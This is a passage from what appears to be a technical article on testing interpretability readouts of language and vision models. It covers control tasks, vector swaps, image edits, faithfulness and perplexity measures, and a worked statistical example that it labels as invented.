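| Soft prompt | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% |
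| Small neural network | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% |

The soft prompt is the best of the three by the random-weight test, since without a trained model it barely beats always guessing the most common label (12.6%). But it is the worst by selectivity. With a random model, it scored only 7.7% on meaningless labels, so it must have been using the trained model to learn those labels. The result of a control task therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, contrary to what Hewitt and Liang assumed. A soft prompt can evidently teach a model a task that the model can't have known before, so a successful readout doesn't show that the model already represented the task.

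### Another input's vector

The most direct control for a readout is to replace the vector with one from a different input and keep everything else fixed, as in the shuffled-vector tests of decoders. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, applied this control to a method for reading concepts such as "black hole" from text-only models. The method proposes candidate concepts, partly from the model's input text, and ranks them by how well they match an internal vector. Because a concept could rank highly because of the input text alone, they kept the list of candidates and replaced the vector with one from a text about another concept.

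In Llama-3.1-8B, the right concept was in the top ten 71.1% of the time with its own vector and 1.0% of the time with the other vector. Across five models, the rate fell from 61–88% to 1–11%. Each list had at most 50 candidates, so a random order would put the right concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The other vector did worse than chance, presumably because it ranked concepts from its own text higher.

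For the dog photograph, the researcher would keep the question and any starting caption but replace the photograph's vector with that of a bowl of soup. Any word that still appears in the optimized prompt is suspect. This swap only tests the broad subject, however. To test "red", the researcher should use the vector of a similar dog on a green sofa.

The swap also tests only the steps that use the vector. Gong and colleagues included only pairs for which the method had proposed both right concepts, between 98 and 204 of 1,200 pairs per model, so they tested its ranking but not its proposals. In Qwen3.6-27B, proposals made from the text alone included the right concept more often than proposals guided by the vector (61.7% against 43.0%). Verbalizers raise a similar worry, so answering from a rebuilt input is a useful baseline for them.

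A successful swap shows that the text depends on the vector, but not that the model uses the concept. To test whether it does, the researchers edited the model's vectors, removing one concept's direction and adding another's. The answer that fitted the new concept then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 2 to 5% when they added random directions of matching size.

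### One edited object

Editing the picture tests whether each word in the optimized prompt depends on the object it names. In a picture of a dog and a sofa, for example, the experimenter can replace the sofa with a wooden bench, leave the dog unchanged, and repeat the search with the same seeds. "Sofa" should disappear from the prompt and "dog" should stay. The result counts against the readout if "sofa" stays, or if words unrelated to the sofa change more than they do between seeds on the same picture.

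Editing software leaves traces in an image, so the fairest comparison is a picture in which the same software has erased the sofa and redrawn it. The researcher should also check how far the edit moved the image vector. If CLIP gives the bench almost the same vector as the sofa, a faithful readout should hardly change, and "sofa" would correctly show that CLIP barely distinguishes the two.

A captioner that never uses CLIP would pass this test perfectly, because it can see the bench. Combining the edit with a swap catches this. The method receives the edited picture's vector but uses the original photograph everywhere else. A readout of the vector should then mention the bench.

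### Replacing the vectors with their text

When the readout describes a soft prompt, the researcher can replace the vectors with the text and measure how much of their effect is lost. Patel and colleagues propose three measures of faithfulness for this, and use perplexity to measure readability, which they call scrutability:

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Each learned vector with its nearest token's vector | Small differences can carry nearly the whole effect |
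| Output | The model's scores for every possible next token, with the vectors and with the text | An accurate description may still work badly as a prompt |
| Performance | Accuracy on the task, with the vectors and with the text | Two prompts can be equally accurate for different reasons |
| Perplexity | Nothing; it scores how predictable the text alone is | Repetitive or irrelevant text can score well |

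The GPT-OSS soft prompt described earlier, for example, would do very well on distance and badly on output.

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can mislead. With their best soft prompts, the model answered 62% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 38% without a prompt. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "yes" with the soft prompt and always "no" without it. "Yes" also appears repeatedly among the prompts' nearest words. If the model did answer this way, accuracy couldn't distinguish these prompts from an instruction to say "yes".

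A PEZ prompt already consists of real tokens, so replacing it with its text changes nothing, and it gets a perfect score on all three faithfulness measures. Even the prompt for a picture of a campfire that contains "ecuador" scores perfectly. The measures only test whether the text can replace the prompt, so a perfect score doesn't show that the prompt describes the picture.

The comparison also needs a baseline. For a list of nearest words, the baseline is the starting tokens. For text that a model writes about training pictures, it is the with-and-without comparison in SOFT2HARD.

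### Low perplexity without readable text

Perplexity is a reasonable measure of readability until a search optimizes it. For a text of L tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it))

where p comes from a language model. Patel and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity to RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network to write prompts from real tokens. The task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative:

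| What the search rewarded | Example of a five-token prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 81% |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 71% |
| Low perplexity only | Site Style Set Style : | 50% |

The reward lowered perplexity and reduced accuracy by ten percentage points, but the prompt was still unrelated to films. With 15 tokens, the combined reward produced a prompt containing only "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times.

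Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model assigns a high probability to another "Manager" after "Manager Manager Manager". Suppose a 15-token prompt has three surprising tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and twelve repeats, each with a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is about 7. A sensible sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 30 has a perplexity of 30, so the search would favor the repetitive prompt.

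A penalty for repetition would block this trick, but not predictable text on an unrelated subject, like the line of C++ in the *Prompt Waywardness* experiments. A safer test of readability is one the search didn't optimize, such as whether people who haven't seen the photograph can use the text to pick that photograph out from several similar ones. Patel and colleagues' low-perplexity prompts for film reviews also differed from one stage of training to the next, so they would have failed the first control, which takes the least effort.

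### Ten runs on the dog photograph

The counts in this example are invented. A PEZ search runs ten times under each condition, and each word is counted at most once per run. The stray word is "velvet", which a reader could easily accept because some sofas are velvet. PEZ has no labels to scramble, so a target vector with shuffled entries replaces the meaningless labels.

| Condition | "dog" | "sofa" | "velvet" |
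|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tokens, random starts | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Eight tokens, starts taken from a recipe | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sixteen tokens, random starts | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Random weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled target vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector of a bowl of soup | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sofa replaced with a bench | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that replacing "velvet" with a random token lowers the cosine in every prompt that contains it. "Velvet" then passes several controls, because it recurs across seeds and starting tokens, disappears with random weights, and contributes to the score. Only the photographs of the soup and the bench expose it as an artifact. It might move any text's embedding towards the region of image embeddings, which would raise the cosine with every photograph.

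Whether three appearances in ten runs could be chance depends on what chance means. If PEZ filled its eight positions with tokens drawn evenly from CLIP's 49,152, a run would contain "velvet" with probability 8/49,152, or 0.00016. The probability of three or more in ten runs would be about

120 × 0.00016³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The probability that some token, not necessarily "velvet", would recur three times by chance is only about 1 in 40,000, so by this calculation "velvet" must mean something.

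But PEZ doesn't draw tokens evenly. A better estimate comes from running the search once on each of 100 unrelated photographs. Suppose "velvet" appears in 20 of those runs. The probability of three or more in ten is then

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ − 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.32

so it would happen about a third of the time. If 20 different tokens were this common, about six of them would recur at least three times for any photograph. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a similar mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested.

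A formal test doesn't need many photographs. With B comparison sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If the researcher runs ten searches on each of 20 photographs without dogs, and no photograph gives "dog" as many as nine times, then p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. At about three minutes per search, the 200 searches take about ten hours.

"Dog" and "sofa" pass the controls. If "sofa" appeared in 5 of the 100 unrelated runs, the probability of it appearing in at least seven of ten runs at that rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Its drop from seven runs to one when the bench replaces the sofa is weaker evidence, because a drop at least that large would happen about 1% of the time if the edit had no effect.
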